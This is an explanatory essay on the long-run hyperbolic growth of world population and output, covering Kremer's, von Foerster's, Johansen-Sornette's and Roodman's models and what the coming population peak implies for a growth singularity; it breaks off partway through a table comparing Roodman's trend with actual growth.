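# Long-run growth of world output and population, and what the coming population peak means for a growth singularity

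## World population and output since 10,000 BC

About 4 million people were alive in 10,000 BC, around the time farming began, and about 8.3 billion are alive now. Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for prices. For most of the past 12,000 years, population and GWP grew faster in percentage terms as they got larger. A curve with that property, extended forward, reaches infinity at a definite date, called a growth singularity. Several well-known fits put that date in this century. Almost nobody takes the infinity literally. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, treat it as a sign of an approaching change of regime, while others treat it as a rough forecast of very fast growth.

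Population growth has slowed since the late 1960s, however, and the United Nations expects population to peak in the 2080s and then fall. The dispute is about what we can still infer from the old pattern once population, one of its two main components, stops growing.

### The figures

The most commonly used population figures come from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, an economics paper whose table goes back a million years. For the farming era, Kremer relied mainly on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's atlas of population history. The GWP figures below come from Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a study from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Roodman reports GWP in 1990 dollars and converts currencies by purchasing power.

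| Year | Population (millions) | GWP per person (1990 dollars) | GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 400 | 1.6 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 444 | 22.2 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 467 | 78.4 |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 |
| 1500 | 425 | 625 | 274 |
| 1750 | 720 | – | – |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | – | – |
| 1950 | 2,516 | 2,104 | 5,318 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 |
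| 2026 | 8,300 | – | – |

The populations for 1820 and 2019 are Roodman's. The 2026 figure is a UN projection for 1 July, reported in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month. Roodman's population estimates differ slightly from Kremer's in some years, so the columns do not always multiply out exactly.

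Roodman has no GWP estimate for 1750 or 1900. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long 1998), which uses a different method, puts GWP at $477 billion in 1750 and $2,052 billion in 1900, before an optional adjustment for new kinds of goods. The essay is also a likely source of confusion about world population in 1900. Its text gives 1.8 billion, but its table gives 1.625 billion, the same as Kremer's figure, and reaches 1.813 billion only in 1920.

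The early population figures are rough guesses. Scholars built them from scattered censuses and from assumptions about how many people a given kind of farming could feed. A U.S. Census Bureau table of rival estimates gives ranges of 1 million to 10 million people for 10,000 BC and 170 million to 400 million for AD 1. Roodman borrows error ranges of plus or minus 100% for 10,000 BC and 75% for AD 1.

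### Doubling times

A doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. The average doubling time between two dates in the table is the number of years between them divided by the number of times population doubled. Population rose 42.5-fold between 10,000 BC and AD 1, which is 5.4 doublings in 10,000 years, or one about every 1,850 years.

| Period | Population multiplied by | Doublings | Average doubling time (years) |
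|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 42.5 | 5.41 | 1,850 |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 2.5 | 1.32 | 1,130 |
| 1500 to 1750 | 1.69 | 0.76 | 330 |
| 1750 to 1900 | 2.26 | 1.17 | 128 |
| 1900 to 1950 | 1.55 | 0.63 | 79 |
| 1950 to 2026 | 3.30 | 1.72 | 44 |

If the population in 1900 was 1.8 billion, the doubling time for 1750 to 1900 would be about 113 years, which hardly changes the pattern. The figure at the top of the table is much less certain. The extreme population estimates for 10,000 BC and AD 1 allow an average doubling time anywhere from about 1,160 to 2,450 years.

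Long averages also hide some large reversals. Population doubled about every 570 years between 1000 BC and AD 1, but over the next millennium it grew at a rate that would double it in 1,560 years. Kremer's table shows no growth between 200 and 400, a fall in the century of the Black Death, and no growth again between 1600 and 1650. The acceleration is therefore a tendency over thousands of years, and a few slow centuries were not enough to prove that it had ended.

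GWP followed a similar course but rose more steeply toward the end. Its average doubling time was about 1,780 years from 10,000 BC to AD 1, 830 years from AD 1 to 1500, 220 years from 1500 to 1820, 46 years from 1820 to 1950, and 18 years from 1950 to 2019.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. A population that grows 1% a year doubles about every 70 years, whatever its size. On a graph whose vertical axis gives equal space to each tenfold increase, exponential growth makes a straight line. Johansen and Sornette plotted world population this way from the start of the Christian era to 1970, and the line bends strongly upward. The bend shows that growth was superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate itself rose and doubling times shortened.

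Hyperbolic growth is the kind of superexponential growth that matters most to the dispute. Write y for the size of the population or the economy, and g for its growth rate. Then

g = s·y^B

where s is a constant and B is the scale exponent, which measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is zero, g always equals s and growth is exponential. If B is one, g is proportional to y: twice the people, twice the growth rate. This is the strict hyperbolic case. With B at 0.5, an economy has to become four times as large before its growth rate doubles.

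A positive B also implies that people affect one another's growth. If a bridge joined two isolated islands with equal populations, each growing at 1% a year, their combined population would still grow at 1% under exponential growth, but at 2% under strict hyperbolic growth.

The solution takes a few lines. The yearly increase in y is the growth rate times y, so

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y^(1+B) and integrating from a starting size y₀ at time zero leads, for B above zero, to

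y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The expression in brackets starts positive and shrinks steadily as time passes. As it approaches zero, y grows without limit, because the exponent outside the brackets is negative. It reaches zero when t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B). Since the starting growth rate g is s·y₀^B, this simplifies to

time left = 1/(B·g)

The formula depends only on the scale exponent and the present growth rate, not on the size of the economy. Following the doublings shows why the time is finite. When B is one, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 25 years, the next takes 12.5, then 6.25, and the infinite series adds up to 50 years.

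Kremer's table puts world population at 3,019 million in 1960, with growth of 2.0% a year over the following decade. With B = 1, the time left until the singularity is 1/(1 × 0.02), or 50 years, which puts it in 2010. Population would have passed 6 billion in 1985 and 12 billion in 1997. It was actually about 4.8 billion in 1985 and 6.9 billion in 2010. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language companion to the technical study, Roodman dates the peak in population growth to 1968, at 2.1% a year. The UN projects growth of 0.83% for 2026, a rate at which population would take 84 years to double.

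GWP doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, which works out at about 3.65% a year. If B = 0.5, the time left from 2019 is 1/(0.5 × 0.0365), or 55 years, which puts the singularity around 2074. Each doubling would take about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the next three would take about 16, 11 and 8 years. Growth would stay below 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive growth", until less than seven years before the singularity, when output would already be about 67 times its 2019 level.

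These dates are sensitive to B. With the same 3.65% growth and a B of 0.1, the time left until the singularity is 274 years, and it grows without limit as B approaches zero. The dates also depend on the assumption that the current growth rate lies on the long-run curve. A curve fitted to thousands of years of data can give quite a different date if recent growth has been unusually fast or slow.

Some evidence supports using different exponents for population and output. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) compares two curves over AD 1 to 1973 and finds that a simple hyperbola (B = 1) fits population better, while a quadratic hyperbola (B = 0.5) fits output better. These results are compatible because, if income per person rises in proportion to population, output rises with the square of population, and the square of a simple hyperbola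 is a quadratic hyperbola.

The close fits are weaker evidence than they might seem. For population, the better curve explains 99.91% of the variation and the worse one 99.63%, but almost any curve that stays low for centuries and then rises steeply will fit such data well. The comparison also stops in 1973, just after population growth had peaked.

### The Malthusian economy

Before about 1800, GWP depended mostly on the number of people. This was because of the Malthusian mechanism, which the English economist Thomas Malthus described in 1798. If a better plough raises the harvest by a tenth, families eat better, more of their children survive, and the population grows. But the amount of land stays the same, so each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the last, and income per person falls back towards subsistence. In the long run, the population is larger but about as poor as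 before.

Kremer puts this into a short model. Let A stand for the level of technology, P for population and a for a number between zero and one. With land fixed, output is A·P^a, so income per person is A·P^(a−1), which falls as P rises. Population stops growing when income per person reaches the subsistence level, m. Solving for P gives

P = (A/m)^(1/(1−a))

Here 1 − a is the share of output that goes to landowners. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate of this share. If it is one-third, population varies with the cube of technology, so a 10% improvement in technology eventually supports 33% more people at the same income.

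The table fits this account. Between 10,000 BC and 1820, GWP doubled almost nine times. Population growth accounted for about eight of those doublings, and higher income per person for less than one. Some of the agreement comes from how Roodman constructed the data, though. He set income in 10,000 BC at $400, an existing estimate of subsistence, and filled most of the gaps before 1500 by tying income to population.

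Better support comes from evidence that does not depend on any income series. Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), an expanded reprint of De Long's essay, notes that populations with plenty of food and land, such as European settlers in the Americas, grew at about 2.5% a year, while world population grew at 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345. De Long infers that scarcity held population down. Skeletons also suggest scarcity. Preindustrial adult men averaged about 63 inches in height, against 69 inches today, and their teeth and bones show signs of malnutrition and disease.

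### The demographic transition

Rising output stopped speeding up population growth during the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones as societies grow richer and healthier. Death rates usually fall first, while birth rates stay high for a generation or more, so the population grows very rapidly. Then birth rates fall too, and growth slows.

Much of the world went through the phase of fast population growth in the middle of the twentieth century. The global total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates by age, has dropped from over 5 in the 1960s to 2.3, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). Replacement fertility, the rate at which a population keeps its size in the long run without migration, is about 2.1. Africa is later in the process, at almost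 4 children per woman, down from almost 7 in the 1970s. The UN projected in 2024 that world population would peak at just under 10.3 billion in 2084.

The simple Malthusian model cannot explain this, because in it higher income always means more people. Roodman follows the economist Oded Galor, who argues that advancing technology raised the value of education, so parents chose to have fewer children and invest more in each. In Kremer's fuller model, population growth also falls once incomes are high enough.

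GWP doubled 6.6 times between 1820 and 2019. Population growth accounts for 2.9 of those doublings and growth in income per person for 3.8. Rising income has thus become the larger part of growth, so output no longer has to fall when population does. Whether income can keep rising without more people depends on where new technology comes from.

### Three readings of the record

Researchers disagree about whether the growth of the world economy will speed up again, stay roughly steady or fade out once population stops growing. Roodman and others see a single accelerating process, in which a larger world produces more new ideas and therefore grows faster. On this view, the slowdown since the 1960s may be only a pause. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) instead describes steady exponential growth under hunting, then farming, then industry, with a jump to a faster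 rate at each change. A more pessimistic view starts from an equation by the economist Charles Jones, in which the long-run rate of technical progress depends on how fast the population is growing, so growth in living standards fades out when population levels off or shrinks.

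## The view that growth speeds up as the world grows larger

The case for a single accelerating process rests on the idea that people help one another survive and prosper, so a large population can grow faster than a small one. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, expressed this as an equation and fitted it to nearly two thousand years of population estimates. They calculated that if the pattern continued, world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois and offered no economic theory. Kremer supplied one in 1993, and his theory is the main reason to treat the acceleration as more than a pattern in the data.

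### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so each extra fly lowers the growth rate, and the population levels off along an S-shaped curve. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for creatures that cannot communicate well, but argued that those that can will form coalitions. In the limit, the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature, and a bigger coalition may be better at removing dangers and raising living standards. As evidence that humans behave this way, they cited the growth of societies, cities and mass communication, though they did not try to measure any of it.

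They then assumed that the growth rate rises as a power of population, which is the hyperbolic equation of the previous section. They wrote its solution as

N = K/τ^k

where N is population, τ is the number of years left until the singularity, and K and k are constants. The scale exponent B is 1/k.

They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others. They used least squares, which picks the constants that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data. The fit gave a singularity at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, a K of 179 billion, and a k of 0.990, plus or minus 0.009. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

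A k of 0.990 means a B of 1.01, so the fit is almost exactly the strict hyperbolic case. The paper had introduced the growth rate as only a "weak" function of population, but the fitted effect was larger than that. Smith and Moore ask students about this mismatch in a teaching exercise. The coalition argument gives a reason for B to be above zero, but the value of one comes entirely from the data.

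The exact day was a joke. The fraction 0.87 falls in mid-November, but an error of five and a half years is too large to identify a particular Friday. The 13th was von Foerster's birthday, according to the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020), which calls the formula tongue-in-cheek. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* had reported it as the work of "earnest and scholarly equations". Von Foerster and his coauthors did argue seriously that technology had fed a growing population for a hundred generations, so famine was unlikely to stop growth and people would have to stop it themselves. They proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the average family to slightly more than two children, which meant roughly halving the birth rate of the time. The doomsday date assumed no such control. It passed last month with about 8.3 billion people alive.

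Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that the forecast had become steadily more reliable. They wrote that Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his time to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the time left was shrinking too. As a share of the time remaining, the error would have been about 24% for Charlemagne, 26% for Elizabeth and 14% for Napoleon, and it was about 15% for their own forecast, which had a margin of ten years. The proportional error had therefore not fallen in the century and a half since Napoleon, despite better statistics.

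The curve also fits later estimates of the distant past less well than it fitted the original 24. Here it is beside the table that Kremer used:

| Year | Curve of 1960 (millions) | Kremer's table (millions) | Curve lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 95 | 170 | 44% |
| 1000 | 187 | 265 | 30% |
| 1500 | 362 | 425 | 15% |
| 1750 | 684 | 720 | 5% |
| 1900 | 1,481 | 1,625 | 9% |
| 1950 | 2,432 | 2,516 | 3% |

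For AD 1, the curve is well below the lowest figure in the U.S. Census Bureau's range of estimates. The 7% measures how closely the curve followed the estimates the authors had collected, not how well anyone knows the population of the Roman world.

### The argument in Science

*Science*, which had published the paper, printed letters about it over several issues. The first batch, *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), appeared on 24 March 1961 with a reply from the three authors. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists a second batch that year and a further reply in April 1962, titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

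The dispute was between demographers and natural scientists. Demographers based their theories on fertility and mortality, and assumed that population would be stable in the long run. The natural scientists replied that these theories left out people's ability to communicate, and so to increase the resources they live on. They took the long record of total population as evidence of instability.

Simple arithmetic supports the demographers on one point, that population had to leave the fitted curve some years before the singularity, however well people cooperated. On the curve, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years remaining before the singularity. It reaches 4% in 2002, 10% in 2017 and 50% near the end of 2024. Growth of 50% a year would require about one birth a year for every female alive, including infants and great-grandmothers. This limit applies to population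 and not to output, since factories and machines do not take twenty years to mature. The arithmetic also does not show exactly when population would leave the curve, or why.

### Kremer's model

The coalition argument did not explain how a larger population raises its own growth rate. In Kremer's model, the link is technology, which people produce and which limits how many people can live.

The first half is the Malthusian economy of the previous section, in which population, P, settles at a size set by technology, A, and subsistence income, m:

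P = (A/m)^(1/(1−a))

Population therefore grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology, or three times as fast if landowners' share of output, 1 − a, is one-third.

The second half concerns ideas. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once without using it up. A better plough costs the same to invent whether a thousand farmers copy it or a million. Suppose also that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Twice the people then produce twice the inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Kremer writes this as

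growth rate of technology = r·P

where r is research productivity per person. Putting the two halves together gives

growth rate of population = (r/(1−a))·P

This is strict hyperbolic growth, with B = 1 and s = r/(1−a). Growth is hyperbolic only if both halves hold. Population grows exponentially if technology improves at a steady rate regardless of population, and levels off, like the flies in the bottle, if technology does not improve.

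Kremer's model is about the whole world, or any region that shares ideas, even with long delays. Ideas spread between countries, so Belgium is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, and its own population hardly matters. This is part of Kremer's answer to the objection that large countries have often been poor and have invented little in modern times.

The other part concerns poverty. If poor people invent less, extra people could reduce total invention by making everyone poorer. With land's share at one-third, this would happen only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of their income. Also, in the Malthusian story, population grows because technology has already improved, so income stays about the same and, over centuries, more people still means more ideas.

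The assumption that technology grows at exactly r·P is harder to defend, and Kremer relaxes it with an equation from Charles Jones. The yearly increase in A becomes r·P^ψ·A^φ, where ψ measures how research output responds to the number of people and φ measures how much existing technology helps to produce more. The simple model sets both to one. In the general case the scale exponent for population is

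B = ψ − (1−φ)·(1−a)

If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, φ is zero. With ψ still at one and land's share still at one-third, B is two-thirds. Growth still accelerates, though less sharply, so the acceleration does not depend on the convenient choice of φ.

The same formula allows a rival explanation in which population plays no part. If ψ is zero and φ is four, B is again one, but technology speeds up its own growth and population follows. Kremer rejects this on modern evidence. With φ at four, a doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight, yet technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War without such a rise in its growth rate. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, but certainly not past 3.5% in the twentieth. The time series cannot exclude the possibility that φ was about four for most of history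 and has dropped since. Kremer thinks this implausible, because systematic science should have made each discovery more useful to the next. A separate comparison of regions that rising seas cut off from one another after the ice age also favours a role for population.

### The regression on a million years of population

If the model is right, a graph of the population growth rate against population size will be a straight line through the origin. Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990, using a regression to find the straight line that best fits the data. The coefficient in the table below is the line's slope, which is the rise in yearly growth, in percentage points, for each additional billion people. It should be zero if population had no effect on technology. R² is the share of the variation in growth rates that the line accounts for.

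| Data | Periods | Coefficient (standard error) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main series, from 1,000,000 BC | 37 | 0.524 (0.026) | 0.92 |
| Main series, from 200 BC | 27 | 0.537 (0.033) | 0.91 |
| Main series, with more weight on long periods | 37 | 0.504 (0.037) | 0.62 |
| Periods of about 200 years, from 200 BC | 11 | 1.11 (0.155) | 0.85 |
| Durand's estimates | 5 | 0.816 (0.062) | 0.98 |
| Deevey's estimates | 10 | 0.522 (0.030) | 0.98 |
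| Clark's estimates | 18 | 0.497 (0.058) | 0.82 |

The main regression has an intercept of −0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero, as the model requires. The slope for the 200-year periods is higher partly because growth speeds up within each period, so the average rate over two centuries exceeds the rate at the start. Separate regressions for Europe, China and India also give positive slopes.

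The coefficient implies a singularity in 2023. With 3.019 billion people in 1960, a slope of 0.524 gives growth of 1.58% a year. At B = 1, this puts the singularity 63 years later. The result is close to the date calculated in 1960, which is unsurprising because both calculations fit a hyperbola to much the same history.

Kremer considered how errors in the data might affect his result. Random errors should weaken it. If a historian's estimate for one century is too low, growth over the next century will look too fast, which pairs low population with high growth, the opposite of the prediction. Bias in how the estimates were made would be a more serious problem, but the main compilers, McEvedy and Jones, seem to have pictured population rising after great inventions and then levelling off, which would also work against a smooth acceleration. Any gaps they filled by assuming steady percentage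 growth would have the same effect.

The high R² is less reassuring, because ten of the 37 periods largely determine an unweighted line. These are the only periods that began with a world population above one billion, and all of them are since 1850. When Kremer gave long periods more weight, because averages over them contain less noise, the R² dropped from 0.92 to 0.62. The slope hardly changed, which is better evidence for the model than the high R².

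The link between population and growth appears in data from well before industry. Kremer added one period at a time and checked whether the link was statistically significant. In the unweighted version, by the ordinary test, it was significant from 4000 BC until the Roman Empire began to decline, and again in 1000 and 1100. It lost significance with the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, regained it by 1500, and lost it again during the disasters of the early 1600s. With the weighting, it was significant throughout after 4000 BC. Average growth also rose over these long spans, from below 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC to 0.037% from then to AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600.

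Estimates of the scale exponent, B, are much less precise. Four versions of the regression give 1.03, 1.22, 1.43 and 0.91, depending on the weighting and on whether the data stop in 1960. Kremer advises treating these estimates with caution. They make a B of zero very unlikely if the errors behave as the regression assumes, but they do not establish that B equals one.

### Why population growth falls in the same model

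The simple model assumes that population adjusts immediately to new technology. Kremer's full model drops this assumption, and the acceleration of growth then leads to the demographic transition.

Population growth rises with income up to some level and then falls, because education and the value of parents' time make large families more expensive. As the population grows, technology improves faster, so population must also grow faster to hold income constant. That faster population growth requires slightly higher income, so income gradually rises. Eventually technology improves too fast for even the maximum rate of population growth to keep up. Income then rises quickly, which slows population growth.

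The regression gives a rough idea of when this should happen. With a slope of 0.524, it predicts that growth would reach its 1968 peak rate at a population of about 4.0 billion, and the actual population that year was around 3.6 billion. The agreement is partly circular, because the regression includes those decades, but the predicted population at the turning point is about right. Growth also slowed while people were getting richer, and not because of famine or plague, which counts in the model's favour.

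Kremer notes that the simple version of the model would produce an infinite population in finite time if there were no demographic transition. The full version does not lead to infinity, and its outcome depends on how population behaves at high incomes. If population settles at a constant level and φ is one, technology grows at a steady rate from then on. If φ is below one, technology cannot keep growing at a steady percentage rate without a growing population. If population growth turns negative at high incomes, the number of people dwindles towards zero whatever φ is. Growth keeps accelerating only if population keeps growing. Anyone who uses this model to predict a growth singularity after the population peak needs something other than people to produce the extra ideas.

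### Joint curves for people and output

Kremer's simple model keeps income at subsistence, although income had begun to rise well before population growth slowed. The compact model of Andrey Korotayev and Artemy Malkov, whose curves for population and output the previous section compared, treats the two together. Write S for income per person above subsistence. Population grows at a rate proportional to S, because a surplus keeps more people alive, and S grows at a rate proportional to population, because more people produce more inventions:

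dN/dt = c·S·N

dS/dt = b·N·S

Dividing the first equation by the second gives a constant, c/b, so each added person goes with a fixed addition to the surplus. Over the long run S is roughly proportional to N, so population follows the simple hyperbola and output follows the squared one, and both become infinite at the same date. The model shares a weakness with Kremer's simple one. Its first equation makes populations grow faster without limit as they get richer, but since the late 1960s growth has slowed as they have got richer.

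In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette looked for a common singularity date in population, GWP and share prices, and settled on 2052, plus or minus 10 years. Such a date is hard to determine, because ordinary fits gave many different solutions whose errors differed by only a few percent. When they fitted a simple hyperbolic curve to population without fixing the date in advance, they got 2078, with an exponent equivalent to a B of about 0.53, compared with von Foerster's 1.01.

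Johansen and Sornette then added waves to the curve, each shorter than the last by a fixed ratio as the singularity approaches. Waves of this kind occur in some physical systems near a breaking point, such as materials under stress. The new curve had two good solutions, which put the singularity at 2056 and 2079. To test the better one, they refitted the curve to eight versions of the data, with points added or removed at either end. Seven gave similar answers, which produced the range of 2052 plus or minus 10, but the version that stopped in 1970 gave a different one. The curve has seven adjustable constants, and only three of the population figures are earlier than 1500, so a better fit was almost guaranteed.

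A fit to the Dow Jones share index gave a similar date, 2053. It also predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018 to 2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 40,000 in May 2024.

Johansen and Sornette based their change-of-regime reading on physics, where, they argued, friction and limited size always round off a singularity, as when a coin spinning on a table rattles faster and faster and then stops. On this view, the peak in population growth around 1970 is a sign that the change of regime has begun. The peak came some 80 years before the predicted date, but that is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied. The reading is coherent but very hard to test, because both faster growth (as the approach to the singularity) and slower growth (as its rounding off) would confirm it.

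### Why a close fit proves little

All these curves pass near the data, but most of them lack an error process, which is a statement of why the data depart from the curve and how long a departure lasts. For example, a historian's mistake about the population in 1300 changes only one point on the graph, whereas the Black Death reduced the population itself, so every later generation started from a lower number.

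Under hyperbolic growth, the second kind of error has large effects. With B equal to one, the time left before the singularity is inversely proportional to population. Suppose the world was on course in 1350 for a singularity in 2027, 677 years away, and then lost 10% of its people in an epidemic. The time left would rise to 752 years, moving the singularity to 2102. That is a shift of 75 years, while the margin of error published in 1960 was five and a half years. The published margin makes sense only if the gaps between the curve and the data are independent errors that don't change the true path.

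Kremer's regression does better because it includes a random disturbance in each period's growth. Even so, Kremer left a full treatment of shocks to later work, noting that in such a model the size of the shocks would change the expected path of population. The regression also does not easily rule out other explanations. For some growth rates, a variable that grows exponentially over time can entirely replace population in explaining growth. Kremer replies that few obvious economic variables grew this way over the whole period. This is a reason to prefer his theory, but the data alone do not settle the question.

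The fitted curves all show that growth rates have risen over the very long run, but their exponents differ by a factor of about two and their singularity dates by half a century. Judging how likely any of these dates is, or whether the slowdown since the 1960s is an ordinary departure from the curve, requires a model that includes both the trend and the shocks, with both estimated from the same data.

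## Roodman's statistical model of world output

Roodman wrote up the most rigorous version of the acceleration view in 2020 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. It is a model with a trend and random shocks, both estimated from the same GWP series. He offers the result as an "outside view", a forecast from the long record of growth that leaves out whatever else economists know about the present. The usual "inside view" forecast, based on population projections and the steady growth of rich countries, is for world growth of 2.5% a year or less. Roodman's model gives 2047 as the median date for infinite output.

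### The equation

The model starts from the hyperbolic equation g = s·y^B, with y now standing for GWP. Roodman adds a constant drift, δ, and a random shock:

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + shock

The drift is the part of growth that does not depend on size. It is negative if, for example, tools wear out and people lose knowledge. The shocks represent events such as epidemics, wars and lucky inventions. Written out in full, the equation is

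dy = (s·y^(1+B) + δ·y)·dt + σ·√(y·y^(1+B))·dW

where dW is a tiny step in a random walk and σ sets the size of the steps.

Like the Black Death in the previous section, each shock affects all later growth because it changes y and therefore s·y^B. Roodman's plain-language account of the work shows twenty simulated histories that all start from the actual output of 10,000 BC. One reaches infinity by 3000 BC, while others still have not by AD 5000.

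Roodman chose the form of the shock term for convenience. It turns the equation into one that mathematicians had already solved, so he has exact formulas for the probability of any later output. But B then controls the size of the shocks as well as the trend. With the values he estimates, a typical shock over one year is about half a percentage point of growth at the output of 10,000 BC, but about ten points at the output of 2019. Ten points is far too much for the modern economy, whose growth in his yearly figures has stayed between −1% and 8% since 1950. Roodman acknowledges that using B for both purposes may distort the model's estimate of how random history has been.

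### Fitting the model to uneven data

The first two figures in the GWP series are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart. The model can use such unevenly spaced data because, for any starting output and any number of years, it gives the probability of every possible later output. A longer gap gives a wider spread of possibilities.

Roodman fits the model by maximum likelihood. He calculates how probable the actual output of 5000 BC was, given the output of 10,000 BC and some trial values for s, B, δ and σ. He then repeats the calculation for each later date up to 2019, starting each time from the previous date's figure. The product of these probabilities measures how well the trial values account for the whole series, and the best estimates are the values that make it largest. Roodman gives the most ancient figures about a third of the weight of modern ones because they are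 so uncertain.

Kremer's regression gave each period a single random error, but in reality a shock in the first five years of a decade changes growth in the next five. To see how much this matters, Roodman simulated histories with a known B of 0.552 and estimated B from each, using both a regression like Kremer's and his own new method. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 with the regression and 0.05 with the new method.

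Roodman's preferred fit starts in 10,000 BC and uses only one figure per decade after 1950. Yearly figures would include the ordinary cycle of booms and slowdowns. Because all those cycles occur at high levels of output, they could make the link between size and growth look weaker than it is.

### The estimates

The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate of output doubles each time output grows by a factor of about 3.5. The estimated drift is slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero.

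Starting from 2019 output, the model's median year for output to become infinite is 2047. The 95% confidence range for that median is plus or minus 16 years, which differs from the model's range for the event itself. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report from the same organisation, uses the model to estimate when growth would first reach 30% a year. The median is 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

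Under the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but it remained almost certain. The estimate is meaningful only if the model's equation is right, because the calculation allows for random shocks but not for the possibility that growth follows some other law.

One such law would let growth speed up forever without reaching infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of a growth rate proportional to the logarithm of size. Each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas in hyperbolic growth each doubling multiplies it. Successive doublings take times roughly in the ratio 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series has no limit, so this doubly exponential growth does not reach infinity by any date. Roodman points out that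 a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee, which Kremer adapted, had the same property. His test firmly rejects exponential growth in favour of the hyperbolic model, but it does not cover this intermediate case.

### Other series and start dates

Roodman repeated the exercise with different data:

| Data | B (standard error) | Median explosion year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) |
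| GWP from 10,000 BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) |
| GWP from 1,000,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) |
| GWP from 1,000,000 BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) |
| Population from 10,000 BC | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 (48) |
| GWP per person from 10,000 BC | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 (5) |
| GDP per person in France from 10,000 BC | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 (43) |

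All the GWP fits put the explosion in this century. Errors in the ancient figures make little difference if they are all in the same direction. When Roodman lowered every figure by an amount that reflected its uncertainty, the median explosion year moved to 2050, and when he raised them it moved to 2043.

The year in which the data end matters much more. To compare his series with De Long's, which stops in 2000, Roodman cut his own off in the same year. The median predicted year of explosion was then 2031 with his series and 2022 with De Long's. Adding the data for 2000 to 2019 made Roodman's median 16 years later, 2047. The predicted explosion was 28 years away in 2019, only three years closer than it had been in 2000.

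For population, B is about half of Kremer's main estimate of 1.03, and the explosion does not come until 2175, presumably because birth rates have fallen. The lower B still implies a singularity. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman argued that B only needs to be above zero, not equal to one.

The model fits the two income series badly. For both, the median simulated history explodes before 6600 BC, so the dates of 2028 and 2065 deserve little weight.

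In the fit to the full million years, the negative drift is strong enough that an economy below about $77 million a year tends to shrink, and Roodman's series begins at $50 million. Under the model, humanity had a 98% chance of never taking off from there. One explanation is that our ancestors were lucky, and only a lucky species is around to study its own history. Roodman also suggests that the model leaves out too much, including the Malthusian mechanism and the arrival of language. This is one reason he prefers to start the series in 10,000 BC.

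### Where history departs from the model

Roodman also checked how well the model would have predicted each figure from earlier data alone. For 1820, he fitted it to the series up to 1700 and simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulated outputs. He did the same for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern over time.

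Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions from earlier data, even though the fit for 1870 already included the fast growth before 1820. If the shocks were independent, the chance of any three given dates all ranking that high would be one in a thousand. The four results since 1990 are all at low percentiles. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implied.

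The table below compares actual growth with the trend from his preferred estimates. The middle column is s·y^B at the start of each period, with s = 0.000147, B = 0.552 and y in billions of 1990 dollars.

| Period | Growth implied by output at the start (% a year) | Actual average growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
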